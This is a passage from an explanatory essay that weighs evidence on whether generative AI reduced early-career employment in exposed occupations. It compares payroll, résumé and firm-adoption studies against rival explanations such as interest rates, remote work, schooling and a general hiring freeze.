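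Suppose the number of insurance clerks fell behind the number of plumbers by 2 points in the year to November 2021, by 4 points in the year to November 2022, and by a further 18 points in the three years to November 2025. The largest yearly change in the first two years was 4 points, so when M is 1 the gap could have moved by up to 4 points a year without AI, or 12 points over three years. The table leaves out sampling error, which would widen every range.

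| Assumption about the trend without AI | Gap that could have opened anyway | Possible effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends (M = 0) | 0 | −18 |
| Changes up to half as large as before (M = 0.5) | −6 to +6 | −24 to −12 |
| Changes up to as large as before (M = 1) | −12 to +12 | −30 to −6 |
| Changes up to 1.5 times as large (M = 1.5) | −18 to +18 | −36 to 0 |

M is the assumed limit on how turbulent the years after 2022 were relative to those before. The conclusion that AI reduced the number of clerks holds until M reaches 1.5, which Roth and colleagues call the breakdown value. Readers can therefore accept the conclusion if they think the later years were at most as turbulent as the earlier ones, but not if they think they were twice as turbulent.

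Rambachan and Roth offer another version, for trends that change gradually, that limits how much the yearly change can speed up or slow down. In the example, the yearly change went from −2 to −4, a shift of 2 points. If it could shift by 2 points every year, the next three changes could have been −6, −8 and −10, which add up to −24. That would more than account for the 18 points, so the clerks' losses would no longer prove anything. The answer depends on which kind of disturbance the researcher thinks is realistic, and the data alone can't settle that.

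### The pandemic boom in the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same kind of earlier movement in ADP's records. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The researchers attribute roughly 13 of those points to the end of the pandemic boom, which brought relative employment back to its old level by November 2022, and the other 17 took it below that level.

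They argue that if exposed jobs were only returning to normal, the decline should have stopped once they got there. But it continued for more than three years, while interest rates peaked and then came down. They think this points to a lasting change affecting young workers, such as AI, rather than a passing shock.

The speed of the decline weakens this argument, because exposed jobs were losing ground about as fast before ChatGPT as after it. The fall was 13 points between June 2020 and November 2022, or about 5.4 points a year, and 17 points from then until June 2026, or about 4.7 a year. On Rambachan and Roth's measure, the breakdown value is below 1, because a continuation of the earlier changes could account for the whole later decline.

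That benchmark is probably too strict here, because it treats the pandemic as a typical disturbance, and nothing since has matched the sudden closure of shops and restaurants in 2020. Roth and colleagues recommend combining the calculation with knowledge of what else was happening. But the interest rate rises of 2022 and 2023 were the steepest in four decades, so the later years were also disrupted.

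The continued widening also does not prove that firms kept cutting their hiring, because a single cut can take years to work its way through a four-year age group. Suppose firms hire 100 people a year at age 22 and all of them stay until they turn 26, so the group has 400 members. In spring 2022 the firms cut hiring to 80 a year. The group falls to 380 after one year, then to 360 and 340, and levels off at 320 in spring 2026. It shrinks by 5% of its original size each year for four years because of one cut made before ChatGPT was released.

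Young staff at real firms also resign, so most of the fall in their numbers after a single hiring cut would come early. In ADP's data the shortfall still grew by about 4 points between July 2025 and June 2026, which suggests that hiring fell again after 2022 or never recovered when rates came down. The next few years will be a better test, because a single cut in 2022 could not keep widening the gap once everyone hired before it has turned 26.

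The best-known part of the pandemic boom was in technology. Frank and colleagues note that advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply, as firms corrected for earlier over-hiring. A US tax change that year also required companies to deduct research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. Either could have cut junior hiring in one of the most exposed occupations. But a slump confined to technology cannot explain the gap, because the estimate barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped computer occupations from the Stanford analysis, and it was only slightly smaller when they dropped technology firms.

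### Testing interest rates directly

Frank and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the difference in unemployment risk between exposed and less exposed occupations varies with the Federal Reserve's rate. At a rate of zero, the estimated risk is 66% lower in a fully exposed occupation than in one with no exposure. At 5%, it is only 19% lower. After they accounted for this link between exposure and rates, exposure had no significant additional effect following ChatGPT's release. When they left the link out, their estimates suggested that the release had raised the relative risk in exposed occupations by about 80%.

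So a study that ignores interest rates can easily find a large AI effect that is not there. It is just as possible to mistake an AI effect for an effect of interest rates. Before ChatGPT's release, the Federal Reserve's rate was above 3% in only two months of the data, October and November 2022. High rates and widespread AI therefore arrived almost together, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that rates caused the change.

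One way round the problem is to measure how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates using data from before AI could affect employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this with estimates by the economists Zens, Böck and Zörner of how employment responded to rate changes before 2020. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changed the gap in employment growth for young workers between the most and least exposed quintiles, which went from 17.9 points to 17.8. In the larger panel of firms that starts in 2021, the adjustment reduced the gap from 19.3 points to 17.4.

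*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply to critics by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), reports that jobs more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing and has little exposure to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet take the opposite view. Both sides cite research by Zens and colleagues, which found that rate rises hurt workers more if their tasks were easy to automate. Both readings can fit that research, because the tasks that were easy to automate before 2020 are not necessarily the ones language models can do.

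The adjustment depends on the accuracy of those sensitivity estimates. They cover occupations in less detail than the exposure scores and do not distinguish young workers from older ones. They also mostly capture the effect of rates on industries that produce goods, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, whereas the worry in 2022 was about software companies and finance. A measure that rates construction as highly sensitive and office work as barely sensitive may miss the effect of rates on those two industries. In that case, adjusting for it would change little even if interest rates had caused the decline.

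Tucker's *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau study, does not rely on those estimates. It measured how hiring, departures and employment in each industry responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Using only unexpected changes avoids confusing the effect of interest rates with the Federal Reserve's reaction to a strong job market. Industries with high AI exposure were not especially sensitive to these changes. From the same analysis, Tucker estimates that interest rates explain at most a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment. The rest could still have causes other than AI, but this is the best evidence against interest rates as the main explanation, because it uses national data and covers services as well as goods.

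### Could AI have cut hiring so soon?

Interest rates do not explain the abrupt drop in young hires that Tucker found at ChatGPT's release, but the drop came so early that AI doesn't easily explain it either. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service staff in the original Stanford study had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not let companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and did not release a version with privacy guarantees for businesses until August 2023. Early models also made frequent factual errors.

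Few firms were using AI. In a Census Bureau survey from the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 6% of businesses with 250 or more employees had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and fewer than 10% planned to in the next six months. The survey probably misses employees who used chatbots on their own initiative, but employers unaware of that use would have little reason to cancel graduate recruitment because of it.

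Employers could have slowed hiring because of what they expected AI to do, before they started using it. A manager who is unsure what beginners will be doing in two years has a reason to leave a post unfilled. If so, the drop would still be an effect of ChatGPT's release, but not of anyone using AI at work.

The direct evidence on expectations does not favour this idea. Frank and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of how much white-collar work AI could automate. The employers raised their own estimates but did not change their hiring plans, and many expected higher productivity and new kinds of jobs. Reported plans may differ from actual hiring decisions, and the experiment took place years after the initial surprise of ChatGPT. Still, expectations about ChatGPT cannot explain a decline that began in spring 2022. Some programmers had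 the AI tool GitHub Copilot from that June, but it could hardly have affected office administrators or lawyers.

An AI effect most plausibly began in 2024. In their reply to critics, Brynjolfsson and colleagues dated the decline with their within-firm comparison, which also removes much of the effect of interest rates. They found that the relative decline among the most exposed young workers became significant only in 2024, and concluded that other factors were at least partly responsible for the earlier fall. A start in 2024 also fits what is known about AI adoption much better than a start in late 2022.

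The size of this later effect is uncertain. The reply put it at about 16% by October 2025, while the August 2026 revision, which matches job titles to occupations differently, puts it at about 7% in the most exposed quintile. The overall gap in ADP's data has widened fairly steadily since November 2022, so roughly two thirds of the widening has happened from 2024 onwards. AI is a credible cause of some of the widening in this later period. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom are at least as likely as AI to explain the decline before 2024.

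## Could remote work, education or a general hiring freeze explain it?

Besides interest rates and the end of the hiring boom, each of three changes in these years could have hurt beginners in jobs exposed to AI, even if AI had no effect. Many office staff began working from home and kept doing so, students lost months of ordinary schooling, and employers in most industries became slower to hire.

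### Why remote work could hurt beginners

Beginners learn much of an office job from the people sitting near them. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) studied software engineers at a large US company where some teams sat together and others were split between two buildings. Before the pandemic, engineers on teams that sat together received 1.92 more comments on each program they wrote than engineers on split teams. After the offices closed, that gap shrank by 1.47 comments. Younger and newer engineers gained most from sitting near colleagues, but experienced engineers wrote less code when they did, presumably because they spent time helping.

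Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, model how this affects hiring. A firm hires a beginner partly for the work they do now and partly for the senior employee they may become. In the model:

value of a beginner = (yearly profit + promotion rate × value of a senior) ÷ (interest rate + promotion rate + leaving rate)

Suppose a senior employee is worth $100,000 to the firm. A beginner brings in $10,000 a year after pay, 25% of beginners become senior each year, 20% leave, and the interest rate is 5%. A beginner is then worth (10,000 + 25,000) ÷ 0.50, or $70,000. Remote work makes supervision take more time and slows learning, which might cut the yearly profit to $5,000 and the promotion rate to 15%. A beginner's value then falls to (5,000 + 15,000) ÷ 0.40, or $50,000. If beginners and seniors cost the same to recruit, the beginners' share of hires drops from 41% to 33%.

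The same mechanism should raise unemployment among young people in jobs that can be done from home, and it did among graduates, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Between 2017–19 and 2022–24, unemployment rose by about 1 percentage point among graduates aged 28 or younger in these jobs and fell slightly among older ones. In other jobs, there was little difference between the age groups. In a New York Fed post, *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) estimate that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment. But unemployment figures miss the young people who took other jobs instead.

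### Comparing remote work with AI exposure

The occupations that moved to remote work are mostly the ones that AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations by remote work and by AI exposure, and found a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and accountants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and building labourers are near the bottom. A researcher who looks only at AI exposure could therefore easily mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

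Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires, which Revelio Labs compiled from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from Lightcast. The data cover the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires fell to about 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Lambert and Schindler measured AI exposure with the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. They measured remote work by the share of each occupation's advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered remote or hybrid work at least one day a week.

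They then compared 2023–25 with 2017–19, using each measure alone and then both together. The joint comparison depends on occupations where the two measures differ. Receptionists and bank tellers, for example, are highly exposed to AI but mostly have to work on site, while sales managers can work from home but are less exposed. For each measure, the table shows how much further the junior share fell, in percentage points, in an occupation that scores one standard deviation higher.

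| Outcome | Units compared | AI alone | AI, with remote work | Remote work alone | Remote work, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires | Occupations within states | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Junior share of hires | Occupation groups within firms | −1.59 | −0.45 | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Share of ads asking for three years' experience or less | Occupations within states | −0.63 | +0.11 | −1.04 | −1.12 |
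| Share of ads asking for three years' experience or less | Occupation groups within firms | −1.03 | −0.15 | −1.29 | −1.17 |

When the regression includes remote work, none of the AI estimates is clearly different from zero, while the remote-work estimates barely change. The result for hires holds in each of the four countries, although AI exposure still matters in one of the British comparisons.

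Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with similar firms that did not. The junior share of hires later fell by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that advertised them. This is stronger evidence than an exposure score because it is based on what firms offered. But Lambert and Schindler had no equivalent data on which firms adopted AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that firms with remote work were later more likely to adopt it. Some of the apparent effect of remote work could therefore be an effect of AI. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate digital tasks, which made the work easier to hand to AI.

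The accuracy of the two measures also matters. When a regression includes two related measures, the more accurate one tends to pick up part of the other's effect. The remote-work score is based on what employers offered, while the AI score is a judgement of what AI could do. Lambert and Schindler tested this by simulating data in which only AI mattered and adding random errors to the AI score. Even when the errors varied as much as the score itself, the effect was wrongly attributed to remote work only 4.8% of the time. That largely rules out random error as an explanation, but not systematic error, such as rating a job as exposed when no employer uses AI in it.

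The timing does not fit the remote-work explanation well. Remote work was most common in 2020 and 2021, but employers hired young people eagerly in 2021 and early 2022. Lambert and Schindler suggest that firms changed their hiring only once emergency arrangements had become permanent. That is plausible, and the worker shortage in 2021 may also have left firms little choice but to train beginners remotely.

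### The Stanford replication

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison of occupations within states using ADP's payroll records and got the opposite result. When they tested each measure separately, the junior share of hires had fallen by 1.06 points by 2025 for each standard deviation of AI exposure. The equivalent fall for remote work was 0.32 points, which was not clearly different from zero. When they included both measures, the fall associated with AI exposure grew to 1.52 points, while remote work was associated with a rise of 0.59 points.

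The replication is less decisive than those numbers make it seem. Its figures are measured against 2019, and the joint AI figure for 2018 was already −0.59. Measured against 2018, the 2025 figure would be about −0.9, which is still a fall but a smaller one.

Remote work also makes little difference to the main gap in ADP's data, between young people's employment growth in the jobs most and least exposed to AI (the top and bottom quintiles). Adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure narrows it only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. The gap appears even among jobs that people cannot do from home, where remote work cannot have made training harder. But few such jobs are highly exposed to AI, and those that are include bank tellers and file clerks, which older software was already replacing.

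The results probably conflict partly because the studies define "junior" differently. Revelio assigns seniority from a person's job title and work history, and Lambert and Schindler count its two lowest levels as junior. In 2019 these levels made up 67% of US hires, far more than the share in their early twenties. A 40-year-old starting again in a new field could count as junior, while a 25-year-old with a more senior title might not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age instead. If remote work mainly makes employers ask for more experience, and AI mainly reduces the number of graduates they recruit, both results could be right.

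The samples also differ, since one comes from online résumés and the other from payrolls at ADP's clients. Lambert and Schindler's result for hires still holds when the sample is limited to the United States, so the choice of countries does not explain the disagreement. Applying job-title seniority to ADP's records would show how much of the disagreement comes from how seniority is defined. For now, remote work remains a serious alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in the junior share of hires, but a weaker one for the employment gap in ADP's data.

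### Is education a rival explanation or part of the effect?

Adjusting for education reduces the Stanford estimate more than anything else the researchers tried. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile lagged growth in the least exposed from November 2022 to June 2026, at firms present since January 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap (points) | Standard error |
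|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Graduates, interest rates and remote work together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

The adjustment for graduates compares occupations that employ similar shares of them. The 9.1-point gap is weakly significant, and the 8.0-point gap is not significant. In the larger panel of firms that starts in 2021, including the share of graduates shrinks the gap from 19.3 points to 5.9, and the 5.9-point gap is not significant.

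Whether the adjusted or unadjusted figure is better depends on what the share of graduates represents. It may be a confounder. For example, school closures during the pandemic may have left new graduates less well prepared, and employers may have hired fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Chandar finding that falling average skills among graduates explain a sizeable part of the recent slowdown in their pay advantage. If the share is a confounder, the adjustment removes a bias and the smaller figure is better.

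But education may also be part of the way AI affects employment. If language models replace the codified knowledge that universities teach, they should hurt young people most in jobs that employ many graduates. In that case, adjusting for the share of graduates removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

Suppose employment of young people falls by 9% in graduate jobs that are highly exposed to AI, stays level in other graduate jobs, and rises by 9% in non-graduate jobs with little exposure. The gap between the first and last groups is 18 points, and the gap between the two groups of graduate jobs is 9. If poor schooling held back all graduates by 9 points, AI accounts for the other 9, but if AI made all graduates' knowledge less valuable, it accounts for all 18. The employment figures are the same in both cases, so regression on them cannot distinguish the two explanations.

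Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates, roughly 9 points (adjusted) and 18 points (unadjusted), as the ends of a range. The true figure could lie between them if both things happened. It could also lie outside the range if something else that hurt exposed jobs, such as the end of the pandemic boom, distorted both estimates. The 95% interval for the adjusted estimate runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 1, so it includes both the unadjusted estimate and zero.

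Part of the imprecision comes from a lack of comparable jobs. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates, so there is no barely exposed graduate occupation to compare with accountancy or programming. The regression estimates how such an occupation would have fared by extrapolating from jobs with fewer graduates.

Looking at jobs with few graduates avoids some of this problem. In occupations where at most 30% of workers have a degree, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed, with the gap visible up to age 30. A slump limited to graduates can't explain this gap. In occupations where at least 70% have a degree, employment of young workers generally fell, with only small differences by exposure.

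Something other than AI may have caused the decline across graduate jobs, or AI may have affected even the less exposed ones, which are still more exposed than cleaning or building work. The gap between more and less exposed non-graduate jobs is harder to explain without AI, although many of the highly exposed ones are clerical and may have been shrinking anyway.

### A low-hire, low-fire economy

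In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), William Rodgers and Alice Kassens argue that the main problem for young people is a general shortage of openings. They describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, in which firms keep their staff but add few new ones. Job openings have declined steadily since April 2023, while layoffs have stayed low. Such a freeze mainly affects people who need to be hired. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds in work fell by 2.2 percentage points, while the share of 25- to 64-year-olds in work rose slightly.

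Fewer resignations may be part of the reason. EIG's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* notes that the quit rate has fallen from its post-pandemic peak. Employers may also become choosier. In a model by Forsythe (2022), firms hire all kinds of applicants when there are few for each vacancy, but only experienced ones when there are many.

A general freeze could open a gap between exposed and less exposed jobs, because young people enter them at different ages. Suppose shops hire 100 people a year at 18, accountancy firms hire 100 a year at 22, and nobody leaves before turning 26. Each occupation then has 400 staff aged 22 to 25. Now every employer cuts hiring by 20%. Three years later, the accountancy firms have 340 staff in that age group. The shops still have 400, because everyone in the group joined before the cut. The 15% gap is close to the one in ADP's records, although both occupations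 cut hiring equally and AI played no part.

If this explanation were right, a freeze should hit less exposed jobs at least as hard among workers aged 18 to 21, as in the example, where the shops' staff in that age group fall from 400 to 340. But ADP's records show a similar gap at 18 to 21, with weaker employment in the more exposed jobs, although the sample is smaller and more volatile. The gap in jobs that need no degree also counts against the explanation, because people enter those jobs at similar ages whether or not the jobs are exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than a general freeze would imply.

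Still, the freeze is real, since ADP's hiring rates fell at every age and exposure level. Lambert and Schindler's figures also suggest that much of the fall in the junior share of hires was common to most occupations. By 2025 that share had fallen by 4 to 5 points more in occupations well suited to remote work, such as financial analysis, than in skilled trades such as carpentry. The overall fall was larger, at 8 to 11 points, so the junior share must also have fallen in jobs with little exposure to either AI or remote work.

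Rodgers and Kassens tried to measure how much the freeze matters in a follow-up, the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026). They used differences between states and months to relate young people's employment to job openings, ads for jobs requiring AI skills, and three other factors. The table shows the results for two groups of new entrants from April 2023 to December 2025, in percentage points of the share employed.

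| | Recent college graduates | New entrants with no more than a high school diploma |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change | −3.23 | +0.81 |
| Attributed to job openings | −2.64 | −0.81 |
| Attributed to advertisements for AI skills | −0.79 | −0.26 |
| Attributed to shrinking manufacturing | +2.22 | +0.85 |
| Attributed to the other two factors | +0.15 | +0.05 |

They conclude that the business cycle caused most of the fall in employment and that AI added to it, especially for graduates. But the five factors together imply a fall of only about 1.1 points for graduates, a third of the actual fall. The calculation also implies that the decline of manufacturing raised graduates' employment by more than 2 points, which is hard to believe.

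The two main factors, job openings and AI, are also hard to interpret. If AI led firms to advertise fewer junior jobs, the analysis would count that effect under job openings. The AI factor measures demand for people with skills such as machine learning, not the use of AI to do beginners' work. A state with many technology firms could have many advertisements for those skills, and its junior hiring could be weak because the technology industry was cutting back.

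A general hiring freeze should hurt all new entrants, and an earlier post, *Young Adults and the Softening U.S. Labor Market* (Kassens and Rodgers, 2025), found that fewer openings had raised unemployment among young people with and without degrees. Yet the actual share in work fell among recent graduates and rose slightly among entrants with no more than a high school diploma. Something seems to have hurt graduates in particular, as AI, remote work or poorer schooling would. But the share fell by 6.3 percentage points among Black new entrants with no more than a high school diploma, far more than it did among graduates.

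### The technology slump and the tax change on software costs

Technology firms had two reasons of their own to hire fewer beginners. They were correcting for their pandemic hiring boom, and from 2022, Section 174 of the US tax code made them spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years, with only a tenth of the cost deductible in the first year.

A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers in the United States would have owed no tax under the old rule. Under the new rule it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it would owe 21% of the other $900,000, or $189,000, despite having no money left. A small firm in this position would have good reason not to hire another programmer.

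When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, the 19.3-point gap at firms present since 2021 shrank only to 19.0 points. When they left out firms in information and computer systems design, it shrank to 16.6. If the slump or the tax change were the main cause, at least one of these exclusions should have removed most of the gap.

The sample without technology firms still includes programmers at banks, and the sample without programmers still includes recruiters and marketing staff at technology firms. The researchers did not report a test that drops both groups, but neither group matters much on its own, so together they probably account for only a few points. These tests also can't detect losses that spread from technology firms to the law firms and consultancies that work for them.

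The tax change may still have affected young programmers, but they are too small a group to move the overall figure much. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States. If the tax rule had been holding back junior hiring across exposed occupations, the shortfall in ADP's records should then have started to shrink, but it kept growing.

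## Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer junior workers?

When researchers compare occupations, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the effects of remote work, a hiring freeze and the technology slump, because every accountant gets the same AI exposure score whether or not their employer has bought AI software. Comparing firms is a better test. Suppose two insurers employ the same mix of clerks and actuaries, face the same interest rates and recruit from the same universities, but only one adopts AI. If junior hiring then falls at that insurer and holds steady at the other, a slump in insurance cannot explain the difference.

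The test depends on four assumptions: junior employment at the two insurers would have moved in parallel without AI adoption, researchers know which one uses AI and since when, neither changed its hiring in anticipation of AI, and the adopter's decision did not affect its rival. These assumptions often fail for real firms, which helps explain why the studies' estimates for junior employment at adopting firms range from a 9% fall to a 12% rise.

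### US firms that recruit AI specialists

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), by two Harvard economists, is the source of the 9% figure. They used Revelio Labs' online résumés for about 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms between 2015 and 2025, along with almost 200 million job advertisements. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work or run it there. A keyword search found possible advertisements, and a language model judged which were really for this role. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had posted at least one. These adopters are only 3.7% of the firms but have about 16% of the employment, because they are mostly large.

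Juniors are people in Revelio's two lowest seniority levels, whatever their age, as in Lambert and Schindler's study of remote work. Junior employment at adopters and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters, relative to other firms, in the first quarter of 2023, and was about 9% lower six quarters later. Senior employment grew faster at adopters from 2015 onward, without a break. The main change at adopters was that they hired fewer juniors. Departures of juniors also fell, but by less.

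Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside each firm, to rule out general trouble at the adopting firms. For example, if junior employment falls 6% and senior employment rises 3% at an adopter, while both rise 1% at a similar firm without AI, the junior-senior gap has widened by 9 points at the adopter and not at all at the other firm. Anything that affected the adopter's juniors and seniors equally cancels out. This comparison also showed a fall of roughly 9% in junior employment relative to senior employment after six quarters.

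A recruitment freeze hits juniors harder than seniors, though. The researchers therefore let junior and senior employment follow separate paths in each industry, so that a freeze across all software firms, for example, could not create the gap. Freezes at individual firms that also happened to be recruiting integrators still could, but two findings make them less likely to explain the whole decline. Junior employment at adopters fell about 7% more in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. After 2023, tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, with no similar change in those for senior jobs.

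These results seem to conflict with experiments in which AI helps novices most. In one customer support study, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, and novices gained the most. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model shows how both can be true. Suppose a firm's juniors work 100 hours a week, and the firm's output stays the same.

- AI takes over tasks that used to fill 40 of those hours.
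- Juniors do their other tasks 25% faster, so 60 hours of work takes 48.
- Because AI helps juniors more than seniors, juniors take on some senior work, which fills 10 hours.

Because juniors work faster, the firm now needs 58 junior hours instead of 100. It therefore needs fewer juniors unless lower costs bring in enough new business. In this example, output would have to grow by 72% to keep all the juniors busy. The advertisements support the first step of the model but not the last, because senior tasks did not measurably move into junior jobs.

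Hosseini and Lichtinger also tracked adopters' junior employment before and after the quarter in which each firm first advertised for an integrator. It started to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and was 8% lower after eight quarters. In the eight quarters before the advertisement, adopters did not differ significantly from other firms. But in the October 2025 version of the paper, adopters' junior employment was already slipping before they advertised, and this earlier decline disappeared only when the researchers left out the information sector. In April 2026 they downloaded the résumé data again to pick up late changes to people's profiles, which may be why the earlier decline no longer appears. Because this result changed between versions, it is only weak evidence that nothing else was affecting junior employment at these firms.

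### Denmark: the same age pattern, but no link to adoption

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses much better data on who works with AI. The researchers worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. In late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces reported whether they used AI chatbots, and whether their employer encouraged this, supplied its own chatbot or offered training. The researchers linked the answers to monthly administrative records of everyone's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

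In these records, early-career employment had fallen in exposed occupations, as it had in the United States. But it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. Total employment, hires and departures also changed similarly in both groups, including among early-career workers. The result held when employers also supplied their own chatbot and training. Humlum and Vestergaard describe their estimates as precise enough to rule out even modest changes.

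The Danish data show a decline in exposed occupations whether or not the employer has taken up AI. This is a serious problem for the AI explanation, because if AI were replacing beginners, the losses should be larger where employers push its use. Remote work, poorer schooling or a general hiring freeze would predict the pattern in the data. Danish labour law is also unlikely to have hidden an effect, because hiring and firing cost about as little there as in the US.

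Defenders of the AI explanation can answer that this comparison understates any effect, since many people use chatbots without their employer's help. About 40% of workers had used one at work even where the employer did nothing, compared with 93% where it offered encouragement, a chatbot and training. Daily use was 7% and 28%. If job losses were proportional to the share of workers who had ever used a chatbot, the comparison would capture a little over half of the effect at the most supportive workplaces (53 ÷ 93). If they were proportional to daily use, it would capture three quarters (21 ÷ 28). A true fall of 10% would therefore show up as roughly 6% to 7.5%, so a large effect would look smaller but would not disappear.

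Timing is a better explanation. The Danish records end in December 2024, and in ADP's US payroll data the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers in the same firm became significant only during that year. The kind of AI may matter too. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot mostly helps them do their own jobs, and about 85% of Danish users who saved time said they spent it on other work. The largest losses in ADP's data were in occupations where people hand over whole tasks, and a firm that hires an integrator is probably closer to automating tasks. Even so, ordinary chatbot use had not reduced junior hiring in Denmark by the end of 2024.

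*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study by Denmark's central bank, reaches a different result with later data. The researchers used the official survey of firms' IT use to find those that first used AI in 2023, followed them in monthly pay records, and compared each firm's employment with the path it was already on. Adopters' employment fell further below its previous path than non-adopters' did, by 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. The gap came from fewer hires, not layoffs, and was much larger in exposed occupations (25% below trend) than in others (7%). Pay did not change.

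The shortfall nearly doubled between the two-year mark and late 2025, so the two Danish studies may disagree partly because one stops earlier. They also define adoption differently. One uses workers' reports of what their employer encourages, and the other uses firms' reports of whether they use AI. The central bank's main results group workers by occupation, not age, so the lower hiring they show in exposed work probably means fewer beginners. Comparing firms with their own past could also mislead, because firms seldom keep up unusually fast growth. If the 2023 adopters had been growing faster than other firms, they would have fallen further behind their old paths even without AI.

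The whole gap in the central bank's study comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. This is hard to reconcile with the US evidence, where Hosseini and Lichtinger find a decline in junior workers among mostly large adopters, and the smallest adopters in another study were growing quickly. Bergeaud and colleagues found no clear difference in total employment in their French comparison.

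### Firms that pay for AI

Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, has records of what its customers pay AI suppliers. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched these payments to Revelio's résumés for 21,559 US firms. Two of the researchers work for Ramp and the third works for Revelio Labs. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. They classed the third of adopters with the highest AI spending per employee in those first months as heavy spenders and the rest as light spenders, then compared both groups with similar firms that adopted later.

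| | Heavy spenders | Light spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1,664 | 3,969 |
| Average staff before adoption | 27 | 193 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | $33.67 | $2.78 |
| Change in total employment | +10.2% | No clear change |
| Change in entry-level employment | +12.0% | No clear change |
| Change in entry-level share of staff | +1.1 points | −0.5 points |

The changes are averages over the two years after adoption. Kharazian and colleagues conclude that the results run counter to the view that intensive AI use is already reducing junior jobs. The direction of change is clear among heavy spenders, but those firms are small and together employed only about 44,000 people, compared with about 768,000 at the light spenders. Most people at adopting firms therefore worked at light spenders, where the entry-level share of staff fell slightly.

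The growth at heavy spenders may also have little to do with AI. Their median growth in the year before adoption was 8.9%, compared with 1.6% at firms that never adopted. About a third of all adopters had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of other firms. A start-up that has just raised money tends to hire people and buy software in the same months. Comparing adopters with firms that adopted later removes lasting differences between adopters and non-adopters, but it doesn't rule out that firms buy AI just as they start to expand.

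The data show signs of this. Before adoption, heavy spenders' total employment differed from that of the comparison firms in 3 of the 11 months tested, when chance alone would usually produce no more than one such difference. By the 24th month, the estimated gain in employment had reached about 57%, though with wide margins of error. A gain that large is more plausible for start-ups that are growing rapidly than for firms that began by spending $34 per employee a month on AI.

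This study and Hosseini and Lichtinger's both take employment figures from Revelio and define entry-level staff the same way, so their opposite results must come largely from which firms they count as adopters and what they compare those firms with.

Ramp's data show a different pattern for freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) followed businesses that had bought work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT's release. More than half of those that used the marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Each dollar cut from freelance spending was accompanied by about three cents of extra spending on OpenAI and Anthropic at the businesses that had relied on freelancers most, and 30 cents at those that had relied on them more moderately.

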